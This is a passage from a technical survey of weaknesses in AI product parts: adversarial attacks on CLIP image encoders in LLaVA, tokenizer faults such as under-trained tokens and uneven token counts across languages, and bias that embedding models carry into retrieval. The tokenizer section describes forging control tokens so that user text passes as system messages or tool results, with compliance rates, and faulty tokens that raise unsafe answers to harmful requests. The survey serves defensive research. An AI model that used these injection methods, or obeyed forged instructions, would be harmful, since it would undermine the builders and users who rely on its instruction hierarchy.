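Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that zero-shot classification stays close to the original. The similarity between a picture and a sentence can change by at most twice the distance between the old and new picture vectors, divided by the length of the longer one. If the longer vector has length 10 and the distance is 0.5, the similarity changes by at most 0.1.

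The FARE repair takes two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computation OpenAI used to train CLIP originally, which took 32 passes through 400 million image-text pairs. FARE needs more computation per picture because it searches for a harmful alteration to each one, but it processes far fewer pictures.

Replacing the original encoder with the repaired one lowered LLaVA's CIDEr score for COCO captions from 115.5 to 102.4 on clean pictures, but raised it from 3.1 to 40.9 under attack. Attacks reduced the score by 60% with the repaired encoder, compared with 97% with the original. TeCoA scored lower than the repaired encoder in both conditions, with 88.3 on clean pictures and 35.3 under attack.

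This test was severe because the attacker had full access to the model and a separate perturbation for each picture. The perturbation limit was 4/255, the same as in the repaired encoder's training. A version of FARE trained with a limit of 2/255 kept more of the clean score (109.9) but fell to 31.0 under the same attack. Builders have to choose between accuracy on the ordinary pictures that make up most of their traffic and resistance to attacks that may be rare.

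The loss of performance in normal use also depends on the task. The caption score fell by 11% on clean pictures, but accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, fell by about a quarter, from 37.1% to 27.6%. A job-screening tool that uses an image encoder on scanned certificates might lose more from the repair than one would expect from the caption scores.

Huang and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of perturbation used in training. They tested the gentler FARE encoder on zero-shot classification with three kinds of universal perturbation. When the attack limited the change to each colour value, as FARE's training does, the average loss was only 13.4%. It rose to 58.3% when the attack kept the overall change small but let some values change more. A patch, which replaces part of the picture with no limit on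 the change, caused a loss of 96.2%. The repair gave essentially no protection against the patch, since the nine unrepaired encoders had lost an average of 96.0% to the same one.

The gap matters because patches also work in the physical world. Hu and colleagues filmed a person wearing their patch from roughly 6 to 13 metres away, and the attack succeeded in 70.8% of indoor frames and 74.0% of outdoor ones.

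### Encoders that do not have to match CLIP

FARE stays compatible with existing products by keeping the repaired encoder's vectors close to CLIP's original ones. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that this constraint limits how robust the encoder can become. A likely reason is that the original vectors depend partly on the same fine pixel patterns that attacks exploit, so an encoder that has to reproduce those vectors cannot ignore the patterns entirely.

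Malik and colleagues built versions of LLaVA around different robust encoders and trained the connecting layer and language model to work with each one. Their best encoder of CLIP's original size was adversarially trained from the start on web-scale collections of pictures and text, without having to match OpenAI's vectors. They tested captioning on two datasets and question answering on four, using 500 pictures from each. The scores below are averages, and the attacks were limited to 8/255.

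| Image encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Robust, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| Robust, web pictures and text | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

Under attack, the web-trained encoder scored about 28 CIDEr points higher than FARE in captioning and 11.7 percentage points higher in question answering. It also did better on clean pictures. The attack limit was twice the one FARE was trained for, which partly explains FARE's low scores here. But with a weaker attack at 4/255, the captioning gap was still 26.5 points.

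The web-trained encoder did not have to stay compatible with CLIP's vectors, but that cannot be the only reason it did better than FARE. The encoder trained only on ImageNet did not have to either, and it did worse than FARE, although it was also smaller. The web-trained encoder had far more adversarial training than FARE's two passes through ImageNet, and it learned from text as well as pictures. A fair test of the compatibility requirement would train two encoders the same way and apply the requirement to only one.

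Malik and colleagues tested a larger web-trained encoder before and after further adversarial training on ImageNet categories. The extra training lowered its score on COCO captions from 57.2 to 43.9 under attack, and from 122.7 to 106.3 on clean images. Adapting a robust encoder to a narrower task can evidently make it less useful to a language model.

Builders can adopt FARE by replacing one file, but to use the stronger encoder they have to retrain the connecting layer and language model. Malik and colleagues offer a way to screen candidates first with little compute. They trained a simple linear map from each robust encoder's vectors to CLIP's, then measured zero-shot classification under attack. Encoders that did well on this test generally made LLaVA more robust, and those trained only on ImageNet did poorly.

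Training the rest of the system on perturbed pictures while keeping the encoder frozen failed when Malik and colleagues tried it with the original CLIP encoder. LLaVA's caption score on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, its accuracy on questions fell from 54.6% to 36.6%, and both scores were zero under the strong attack. If a perturbation removes most of the useful information from the encoder's vectors, the language model has to learn to produce a correct caption with little information about the picture. It may learn to rely less on the vectors, which would explain the damage on clean pictures.

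When the encoder was already robust, the same training raised scores under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 for captions and from 25.9% to 30.2% for questions, but lowered clean scores by 4.0 and 2.4 points. Updating the encoder as well reduced the caption score under attack to 35.1, so the best results came from freezing the robust encoder and training only the parts around it.

LLaVA is still not secure. Even with the best combination, its caption score under the strong attack was less than half its clean score. This is still a very large improvement over the original encoder, and it carried over to attacks that use altered pictures to make the model produce toxic text, although Malik and colleagues had not trained for those attacks.

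### Changing the picture at the time of use

A builder who cannot replace the encoder can take the easier step of adding random noise to each picture before the encoder processes it. Malik and colleagues found that this raised the original LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to levels comparable with the robust models. Scores on clean pictures hardly changed.

Noise helps because an adversarial perturbation depends on a precise combination of small changes. Malik and colleagues compared the vectors of attacked pictures with those of the same pictures before the attack. Their cosine similarity was 0.53 without noise and 0.71 with strong noise. Adding noise changed the vectors of clean pictures much less. In the robust model, the similarity was already about 0.95, so there was little for noise to correct.

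Noise still helped when the attacker knew that the builder used it and prepared a perturbation to work across many noisy copies. It did not help against attackers who knew the defence completely and fully adapted to it. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend noise only where attackers do not know exactly how the product processes a picture. Changing the text prompt, for instance by warning the language model that the picture may be manipulated, gave the original LLaVA almost no protection, because the warning does not change the encoder's vectors.

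## How tokenizers carry faults into language models

Replacing a tokenizer means retraining at least part of the language model, so a supplier's mistakes in building the list of tokens affect every model trained with that list. CLIP is much easier to replace, because a builder can use a repaired copy whose vectors stay close to the original ones.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly joining the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces. Suppose the training text consists of "rain" five times, "train" four times, "trail" three times and "tail" twice. The program starts from single letters and counts every neighbouring pair. The pair a + i occurs in all fourteen words, so "ai" becomes the first new token. The program then replaces each a + i with "ai" and counts again.

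| Pair at the start | Count | Pair after the first merge | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + i | 14 | r + ai | 12 |
| r + a | 12 | ai + n | 9 |
| i + n | 9 | t + r | 7 |
| t + r | 7 | ai + l | 5 |
| i + l | 5 | t + ai | 2 |
| t + a | 2 | | |

The second merge creates "rai". The vocabulary now has six letters and two longer tokens, and "train" is now split into three pieces instead of five: t, rai and n. A real supplier continues until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

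To process new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "rail" becomes two tokens, "rai" and "l", but "lint" remains four single letters because no merge covers it. Text in languages that are rare in the training text is split into small pieces in much the same way. Real tokenizers usually start from bytes, the units computers store text in. This lets them represent any script, but a single Khmer or Amharic character takes three bytes and may need three tokens.

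BPE also leaves unused fragments in the vocabulary. A third merge would create "rain", after which the token "rai" would occur only in "trail". If "trail" later became a token, "rai" would stay in the vocabulary but no longer appear in the tokenized training text.

### Why a tokenizer is hard to change later

A language model keeps a table with one vector for each token number, and training adjusts these vectors along with the rest of the model. If a builder installed a different tokenizer, the number that used to mean "rain" might now mean "tax", and the model would use the wrong vector. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) built a tokenizer for French and notes that a model would need at least a retrained table to use it, with an unknown effect on quality. Adding 24,269 French tokens to the existing tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3 helped only a little. It still needed 1.43 times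 as many tokens for French as for English, down from 1.56.

Suppliers therefore tend to use the same tokenizer for several models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, the company's open models use GPT-4o's tokenizer with added tokens for a chat format. Other organisations also reuse tokenizers, including for models they train from scratch.

### Tokens the model rarely saw

Suppliers often build a tokenizer from a smaller dataset than the one they use to train the model. A string can be common in the tokenizer's dataset but almost absent from the model's training data. Training then barely adjusts the vector for that string's token, so the model has little information about what the token stands for. Researchers call such a token under-trained.

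*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) traces the subject to 2023, when Rumbelow and Watkins documented tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not repeat. It contrasts these tokens with unwanted vocabulary that a model has seen too often. The software developer Simon Willison described a similar case in GPT-4, which gave "jndl" or "jspb" when told to repeat " davidjl". The token may come from the username of a Reddit member who posted 163,477 times in a forum for counting.

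Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, automated the search for under-trained tokens. They looked for tokens whose vectors resembled those of unused tokens or had stayed unusually small, then asked the model to repeat the most suspicious 2%. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

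Their results also show that a tokenizer can work well in its first model and badly in a later one. The developers of GPT-NeoX built its tokenizer from the same dataset as the model, and only 10 tokens failed. In OLMo, which uses that tokenizer but was trained on other data, 178 failed. The GPT-2 tokenizer had 67 confirmed failures in the largest GPT-2 model tested, 103 in Microsoft's Phi-2 and 200 in GPT-J. The pattern fits a mismatch between the tokenizer and the model's training data, though these models also differ in size and design.

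More recent figures are higher, partly because the tests are broader. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. The models failed at least one task on 11.9% to 19.5% of tokens, and failed repetition on about 7% to 10%. Some of these tokens may be well trained, since a model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 failed on 17.2% of tokens and the 70-billion-weight version on 12.4%, although both use the same tokenizer. The rate therefore depends on the model's ability as well as its vocabulary.

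Tang and colleagues first tried to fix the faulty tokens by deleting the merges that produce them. In one Qwen model, deleting the merge for "rastructure" stopped the tokenizer from assembling "Infrastructure", a word the model had handled correctly. The deletions repaired 40.7% of the faulty tokens but broke 6.5% of the normal ones. Because there are far more normal tokens, the overall failure rate rose from 11.9% to 12.7%.

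Tang and colleagues' better method leaves the tokenizer alone and replaces each known faulty token with other tokens that spell the same text. It fixed an average of 85.1% of faulty tokens without affecting normal ones. When the team inserted faulty tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests before the repair and 6.1% after it. But each list of replacements works for only one version of one model, so a builder who fine-tunes the model has to make a new list.

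A supplier can avoid some of these tokens when building the vocabulary. Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, found that many under-trained tokens in code models come from names used in a single software project. One token in the StarCoder2 model is a long string of placeholder Latin with a spelling mistake. Ordinary BPE picks the pair with the highest frequency *F*. One of their alternatives picks the pair with the highest value of

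*F* · log *R*

where *R* is the number of projects that contain the pair. A pair found in only one project scores zero, however often it occurs there. In a test on Java code, this raised the number of tokens that appeared in new projects from 19,585 to 20,552, with slightly better compression. The method also reduced under-trained tokens in small language models, but Chizhov and colleagues did not train a full-sized one.

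### More tokens for the same text

Researchers measure how a tokenizer handles a language by the token premium, which is the number of tokens a text needs in that language divided by the number its English version needs. A premium of 2 doubles the price where companies charge by the token. It also roughly doubles the time a model takes to write an answer and halves the amount of text the model can process at once.

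Early tokenizers had very large premiums. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that the tokenizer used by GPT-2 and GPT-3 has a premium of 19 for Shan, a language of Myanmar. Serval measured more recent tokenizers on professional translations of 1,997 English news sentences. The median premium across 124 translations ranged from 1.69 to 2.15, depending on the tokenizer.

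| Language | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

The tokenizer accounts for only part of the premium. The French translations had 18% more characters than the English originals, which would make them longer under almost any tokenizer. But the differences within each row come from the tokenizers, because the text is the same. Serval also trained several French–English tokenizers with the same vocabulary size and amount of text, changing only the share of French. Raising that share from zero to 25% cut the premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Above 25%, French improved little and English got worse.

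A low token count can be misleading too. *Inherited Weights* (2026) explains that some tokenizers replace text they cannot represent with a single "unknown" token. The Brazilian tokenizer Tucano does this to as much as half of a text in non-Latin scripts. The low count makes the tokenizer look efficient, but the model never receives the replaced words. This might explain why *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* found that a multilingual version of BERT needed less than half as many tokens for Shan as for English.

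*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measures the premium for 20 African languages, which is their number of tokens per word relative to English. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median premium was 1.88, but it reached 7.36 for Amharic and 8.92 for Bambara in the N'Ko script. Counting tokens per word overstates the premium for languages that use fewer, longer words than English. It does not distort comparisons between tokenizers on the same language, because the number of words cancels out. With the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 4, the premium was 2.47 for Amharic but still 8.73 for N'Ko, so a large modern vocabulary can still cover a script poorly.

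Builders who choose an open model to save money may lose part of the saving if its tokenizer splits their language into more tokens. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o, but about 4.5 times as many with Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Pricing rules can widen the cost gap between languages. Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro for prompts over 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation of a long task that resends its whole history at every step, the French version passed this limit at step 29 and the English version at step 41. Between those steps, each French step cost 2.8 times as much as the English one.

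### Traces of the training data

A vocabulary can also reveal which texts a supplier used to build it. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) explains this with a simple model in which a string becomes a token if it occurs at least θ times in the training text. Suppose θ is 1,000 and a product name occurs 700 times on one website and 400 times elsewhere. The name becomes a token only if the supplier included that website, so its presence in the vocabulary is evidence that the supplier did. A common word would pass the threshold anyway, so its presence provides no evidence about the website.

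Jain and colleagues tested whether a tokenizer reveals which websites were in its training text, using 4,133 sites, half of which were included. With a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens, their method ranked a randomly chosen included site above an excluded one 75.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 200,000 tokens, it did so 87.5% of the time. Larger vocabularies have room for rarer strings, so a supplier who enlarges a vocabulary to serve more languages may also reveal more about its sources.

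Removing rare tokens gave limited protection. After Jain and colleagues removed tokens that occurred fewer than 64 times, the best attack still ranked 76.1% of pairs correctly. Lowering this to about 59% required removing about 115,000 tokens, which would make many texts longer when tokenized. The study covers BPE and one English web collection, and it assumes that the attacker knows how the supplier trained the tokenizer and has similar data. The attack identifies the tokenizer's training text, which may differ from the model's.

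Earlier work used tokenizers to estimate the overall mix of a supplier's data, and a model's weights can add clues. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a 2025 post, used OpenAI's open model to argue that the company had trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. The argument relied on the size of tokens' vectors, and a commenter objected that a vector's size has many possible causes.

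### Control tokens that ordinary text can produce

A chat product gives the language model a single sequence of tokens containing the builder's instructions (the system message), the user's message and any results from tools such as a search engine. Control tokens are reserved vocabulary entries that mark where each part begins and ends. The model learns during training to give the parts different authority. In an open model, the written forms of the control tokens are public. If the tokenizer converts those forms into control tokens wherever they occur, text from a user or a web page can pass for the builder's instructions or a tool result.

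*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) audited 256 chat tokenizers from the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public platform. In every one, ordinary text in a user's message could produce a control token. Serval's French tokenizer, built in 2026, also converts a typed marker into a control token, so new tokenizers can have the same fault.

The usual advice is to turn on a setting that splits special tokens in messages into ordinary pieces. All 256 tokenizers offer this setting, but 56.6% remained open to forgery with it on. Builders who use it still depend on the supplier's labels, because it covers only tokens labelled as special, and many suppliers had not labelled the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The setting failed on 84.7% of the 59 Qwen tokenizers but on none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

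Yang and colleagues propose a different default. The product's software inserts control tokens by number, and the tokenizer that processes messages has no written form for them, so anything a user types becomes ordinary tokens. Unlike the repairs for altered images, this rules out the fault completely, although a model may still follow a malicious instruction in plain words. It also preserves the message, whereas filters that delete or alter control-token markers damage legitimate text about them. On questions about such text, models scored 59.9% with the new default, 8.5% with standard tokenization and 2.2% when a filter deleted the markers. Accuracy on normal tasks hardly changed.

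The researchers tested the proposal on five open models and three tasks: judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about a passage. They added an instruction to produce a certain string and counted how often the models complied. They used two such instructions, but only one of them in the tests of forged system messages and tool results, so the table gives the results for that one.

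| How the instruction appeared | Compliance, standard | Compliance, proposed default |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged system message | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

The large improvement for tool results comes almost entirely from one Qwen model, because only two of the five models accept tool results in this form. For forged system messages, the proposed default increased compliance on average, though not in every model. Compliance rose from 25.7% to 90.9% in Llama and also increased in Gemma and Ministral, but it fell from 100% to 71.3% in Qwen and slightly in OpenAI's model. Yang and colleagues point out that the forged marker's text stays in the user's message after it loses its special status. Some models are evidently more likely to obey the forged message when the marker is ordinary text.

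The benefit for forged user turns also depended on the wording. With the second instruction, compliance was 90.8% under standard tokenization and 92.0% under the new default. The change was more useful when the system message told the model to treat the user's message as data. Without the new default, that sentence reduced compliance with plain-text instructions to 4.1% in Llama and zero in Ministral, but forged user turns still succeeded at least 98% of the time. The new default lowered the success rate of forged user turns to 50.0% in Llama and 23.3% in Ministral. Yang and colleagues do not report results for forged system messages under this stricter prompt, so the side effect might be smaller or larger there.

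### Faults that appear when parts are combined

Yang and colleagues also tried their default on a model that other researchers had trained to separate instructions from data. The training alone reduced compliance with forged system messages from 98.0% to 20.6%, and the default alone reduced it to 66.6%. With both, compliance was 63.2%, so adding the default undid most of the benefit of the training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) similarly argues that defences against single attacks rarely combine well.

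Tokenizer transplantation, in which a builder adds tokens from a donor model to a recipient, can also create a fault. The donor's vectors do not fit the recipient, so software estimates new ones from the tokens that the two models share. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 65 pairs of models and showed that a vocabulary entry with no noticeable effect in the donor can become harmful in the recipient. Later fine-tuning suppressed the harmful behaviour mainly on prompts that resembled the fine-tuning data.

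Inspecting the donor or the recipient before the transplant would reveal nothing unusual, because the fault does not exist until the builder combines them. This can also happen without an attacker. The developers of GPT-NeoX could have tested their tokenizer thoroughly and still missed most of the tokens that later failed in OLMo. Suppliers' tests of the separate parts cannot replace a test of the combined model, which only the builder may be able to run.

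## How embedding models bias search and retrieval

A builder can replace a product's embedding model, unlike its tokenizer, without retraining the language model. The software uses the embedding model's vectors to find documents, then gives the language model the text of those documents, not the vectors. Any bias in the vectors therefore reaches users through the choice of documents.

### From a question to an answer

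In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers using a collection of documents, such as a company's personnel rules, as well as what it learned in training. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages, uses an embedding model to turn each passage into a vector, and stores the vectors. When a user asks a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector. The software finds the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's, usually by cosine similarity, and gives them to the language model along with the question. The language model then writes an answer.

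Because the software fetches only the top-ranked passages, a small change in a vector can determine whether the language model receives a passage. Suppose each vector has two numbers. The first is higher the more a text has to do with physics, and the second is positive for texts about women and negative for texts about men. A user asks who made an important discovery in physics. The collection has a passage on Marie Curie with the vector (9, 3) and one on Niels Bohr with (9, −4).

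| Question vector | Similarity to Curie passage | Similarity to Bohr passage | First result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0.949 | 0.914 | Curie |
| (10, −1) | 0.913 | 0.950 | Bohr |

An embedding model that learned from text in which most physicists are men might produce the second question vector. It differs from the first by less than six degrees, but if the software fetches only one passage, the language model now gets Bohr's. The difference wouldn't change the result if one passage matched the question much better than the others. It matters most when many documents match about equally well, as with CVs from similarly qualified applicants.

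### Bias in word embeddings

Researchers first measured this kind of bias in word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word a single fixed vector. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied vectors trained on news articles. They found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "computer programmer" and adding the one for "woman" gave a result close to "homemaker". A year later, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed that names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans were.

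Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a repair that, like SentDebias, removed the gender direction, in this case from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this removed the bias on the measure the repair was designed around but left much of the bias in place. They took the 500 words most biased towards each gender in the original vectors and had a program sort the repaired vectors into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the original genders for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the repair. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to other stereotypically female words such as "receptionist".

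Modern embedding models produce a vector for a whole passage, and they too respond to details that should not matter. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Embedding Models*, Dutta (2026) added racial descriptors to otherwise identical descriptions of crimes and compared the descriptions with simple police search queries. The descriptors changed the similarity scores and the rankings in all six widely used models tested. The size of the effect varied between models, so a police force could reduce the bias simply by choosing a different model.

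### One embedding model, six language models

These tests examine the vectors or the ranking, but a user of a RAG system sees only the language model's answer. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of an embedding model's bias reaches that answer. The study paired GTE-base, an embedding model with 109 million weights, with six language models of up to 405 billion weights. The software fetched one document per question.

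They tested two kinds of bias. For gender, 145 questions asked for the name of a person, such as a famous athlete, and both men and women were correct answers. For politics, 200 questions on subjects such as gun control offered a liberal and a conservative answer. Kim and colleagues used the same score for every part of the system:

*b* = (share about women) − (share about men)

The gender score ranges from −1, if every item is about men, to 1, if every item is about women, with 0 meaning the two balance. The political score ranges from −1 (fully liberal) to 1 (fully conservative). The embedding model's bias is the score of the documents it ranks first, so the measure includes any imbalance in the collection. GTE-base scored −0.25 for gender and −0.43 for politics. When given no documents, all six language models favoured men, with scores from −0.51 to −0.67. All but the two Gemma models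 also leaned strongly liberal.

Kim and colleagues then made 120 altered versions of GTE-base, 60 for each kind of bias. They fine-tuned it to place questions nearer to documents about women, or with conservative views, and further from the opposite kind. To protect its general ability, they often trained only the last few layers or averaged the new weights with the old ones. Each version took less than two hours on one graphics processor. They chose 20 versions per task, spanning the range of bias, and connected each to all six language models. For each language model, the documents and questions stayed the same, so any change in the answers came from the embedding model.

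The results fell close to a straight line for every language model:

*R* = *s* · *E* + *L* + ε

*R* is the bias of the whole system, *E* is the bias of the embedding model, and *L* is the bias of the language model without documents. The last term, ε, covers everything else, such as how relevant the document is. The slope *s* is the share of a change in the embedding model's bias that reaches the answers. If *s* is 0.5, raising *E* by 0.4 raises *R* by 0.2. With a slope of 0, the document's leaning would not affect the answers, and with a slope of 1, the answers would follow it fully.

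Kim and colleagues show the slopes only in charts, but two of their reported figures allow a rough estimate. With the original GTE-base, the largest Llama model had a gender bias of −0.64, and the fitted line reaches zero at an embedding bias of 0.32. The slope is therefore about 0.64 / (0.32 + 0.25), or 1.1. The table gives the same calculation for all six models.

| Language model | Gender: original system bias | Gender: embedding bias needed for zero | Gender: slope | Politics: original system bias | Politics: embedding bias needed for zero | Politics: slope |
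|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.62 | 0.38 | 1.0 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| Llama 70B | −0.56 | 0.34 | 0.9 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| Llama 405B | −0.64 | 0.32 | 1.1 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.51 | 0.35 | 0.9 | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 27B | −0.52 | 0.38 | 0.8 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.66 | 0.38 | 1.0 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.5 |

A slope above 1 may partly reflect the scoring. A document that mentions both a man and a woman counts as balanced, but an answer has to name one person.

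The table also shows how a small embedding model could offset the bias of a language model almost 4,000 times its size without changing the larger model. When asked who led a movement for civil rights, the original system retrieved a passage on Martin Luther King Jr., and Llama 405B named him. With an altered embedding model, the system retrieved a passage on Rosa Parks, and Llama named her. Because both answers are correct, Llama was unlikely to contradict either passage.

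The data support the straight line better than they support the equation's explanation of its intercept. If ε were small, a balanced embedding model (*E* = 0) would give a system about as biased as the language model alone. For Llama 405B and politics, the line gives a system bias of roughly −0.04 at *E* = 0, while the language model alone scored −0.81, so ε, which is supposed to be noise, accounts for most of the difference. One probable reason is that only the prompt with a document told the model to base its choice on that document. A builder therefore cannot predict a system's bias by adding up separate measurements of its parts. Kim and colleagues likewise found it hard to tell in advance whether the biases would cancel or reinforce each other.

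This is stronger evidence that bias propagates than most work on fine-tuned classifiers provides, because a RAG system usually has no later training step that could overwrite the bias.

### The cost of a deliberate counter-bias

Almost all the embedding biases in the table that bring a system's overall bias to zero are positive. With a neutral embedding model, most of these systems would still favour men or liberal views, so the builder has to bias the embedding model in the opposite direction.

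Balancing an embedding model for gender or politics can make its searches worse. Kim and colleagues scored models on whether the first result was relevant, averaged over seven collections that include medical and financial questions. The original GTE-base scored 0.526. The versions that balanced gender scored about the same, between 0.519 and 0.528, while those that balanced politics scored between 0.481 and 0.526, a loss of up to 9%. Another method takes less compute. It leaves the weights alone and stretches each question's vector towards the word "female" or "republican", but it lowered the score to 0.419 for most of the gender settings. Picking at random among the top eight documents did not help, because most of those documents already leaned the same way.

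With a single document per question, a system can also score zero for bias while giving users a one-sided answer every time, as long as the two sides come up equally often across all the questions. Every gender question had correct answers of both genders, so the bias tests could not catch the system giving a woman's name where only a man's would be right.

One setting could serve all six language models for gender, since the values needed lie between 0.32 and 0.38. For politics, the values needed range from −0.22 to 0.53. If a builder used the version that suits Mistral with Llama 405B, the fitted line implies that the system's bias would go from −0.47 to about 0.49, replacing a liberal bias with a conservative one about as large. In another test, no version could balance Qwen 2 7B on politics, because the model had a strong bias of its own and responded little to the documents.

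A supplier therefore cannot release one embedding model that makes every product politically balanced. A counter-bias that works in a RAG system would appear in full in a product that only lists search results. The builder knows which language model the product uses and can tune the embedding model to it, but Kim and colleagues offer no way to find the right setting without testing. The setting they found still worked after small changes in the balance of the documents.

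### When the system fetches several documents

Most RAG systems fetch more than one document. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the linear relation to lists of two, three and five documents by giving each position its own slope:

*R* = *w*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*E*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*E*ₖ + *L* + ε

Here *E*₁ is the average bias of the documents ranked first, and *w*₁ is how strongly that bias affects the answers. If *w*₁ were 0.4 and *w*₃ were 0.1, changing the first-place documents from only men to an even mix would change the system's bias by 0.4, and the same change in third place would change it by 0.1.

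To estimate the weights, Zhao and colleagues sorted the documents into two groups, such as biographies of women and of men. For each position in a list, a program picked from the first group with a chosen probability *m*, which makes the expected bias there 2*m* − 1. They tested every combination of several bias levels (243 combinations for lists of five) on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. This design measures how language models respond to a skewed list, but not how an embedding model produces one.

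The weights differed between models and subjects. On politics, Llama and Gemma depended mostly on the first documents, Mistral on the first and last, and Qwen on all about equally. On gender, Qwen gave more weight to later documents. Each position mattered less as the list grew. A few weights in the longest gender lists were negative, meaning that the answers included fewer women when more of the documents in that position were about women.

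Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on combinations they had not used to fit it. For politics, it explained between 90% and 99% of the variation in system bias. For gender, it explained about 99% with two documents, but only 40% for Gemma with five. Gemma often refused to answer the gender questions, and a refusal counts as zero bias, which may be why the formula fits badly there.

In the baseline results, retrieval strongly skewed a fairly balanced language model. Llama alone had a gender bias of −0.07. The collection of biographies scored −0.49, and the top-ranked documents scored −0.80. Llama's bias was also −0.80 with one document, and −0.66 with five. On politics, where the collection was balanced, retrieval reduced Llama's bias from −0.72 to −0.30. Retrieval also made refusals rarer. Mistral declined every gender question when it had no documents and fewer than 1% when it had one.

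The fitted weights let a builder correct the ranking after the search, without changing the embedding model. Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that looks for the most relevant documents whose predicted system bias is within 0.1 of zero. With two documents, it moved Llama's gender bias from −0.80 to 0.02 and kept 89% of the relevance, on a scale where the best available documents score 100% and the worst of 20 candidates score zero. It failed where the formula was wrong. For Gemma on politics with two documents, the program kept the original top results because their predicted bias was within the limit, but the actual bias was −0.16. The method also needs a group label for every document and enough relevant documents from both groups.

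### Replacing an embedding model

Reranking has a practical advantage over changing the embedding model because it leaves the stored vectors unchanged. The same position in a vector means different things in different embedding models, even when their vectors are the same length. A question vector from the new model therefore cannot be compared with document vectors from the old one, so the builder has to run every stored passage through the new model.

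A company with 50 million passages would have to run the new model on every one. If each vector has 768 numbers of four bytes, the new set takes up about 154 gigabytes, and the company has to keep the old set until the new one is complete. It also needs the original text, which it may have deleted. The same applies to a fine-tuned version of the current model, so a repair like Kim and colleagues' takes more than two hours of training. Afterwards the builder has to measure the system's bias again.

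Rewriting users' questions takes fewer resources but can correct only part of the problem. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes biases in how a model encodes documents from biases that arise between a question and a document. Rewording a question changes its vector but leaves any bias in the stored document vectors. A bias repair also cannot keep every new vector as close to the old one as FARE did for CLIP, because it has to move some vectors far enough to change the ranking.

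Suppliers have looked for ways to avoid recomputing stored vectors. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) mentions another group that added image and audio encoders to a text embedding model and froze the original so that its users could keep their stored vectors. The paper also mentions methods that translate one model's vectors into another's vector space. Because translation starts from the old vectors, it cannot restore information that the old model discarded, and it might carry over that model's biases.

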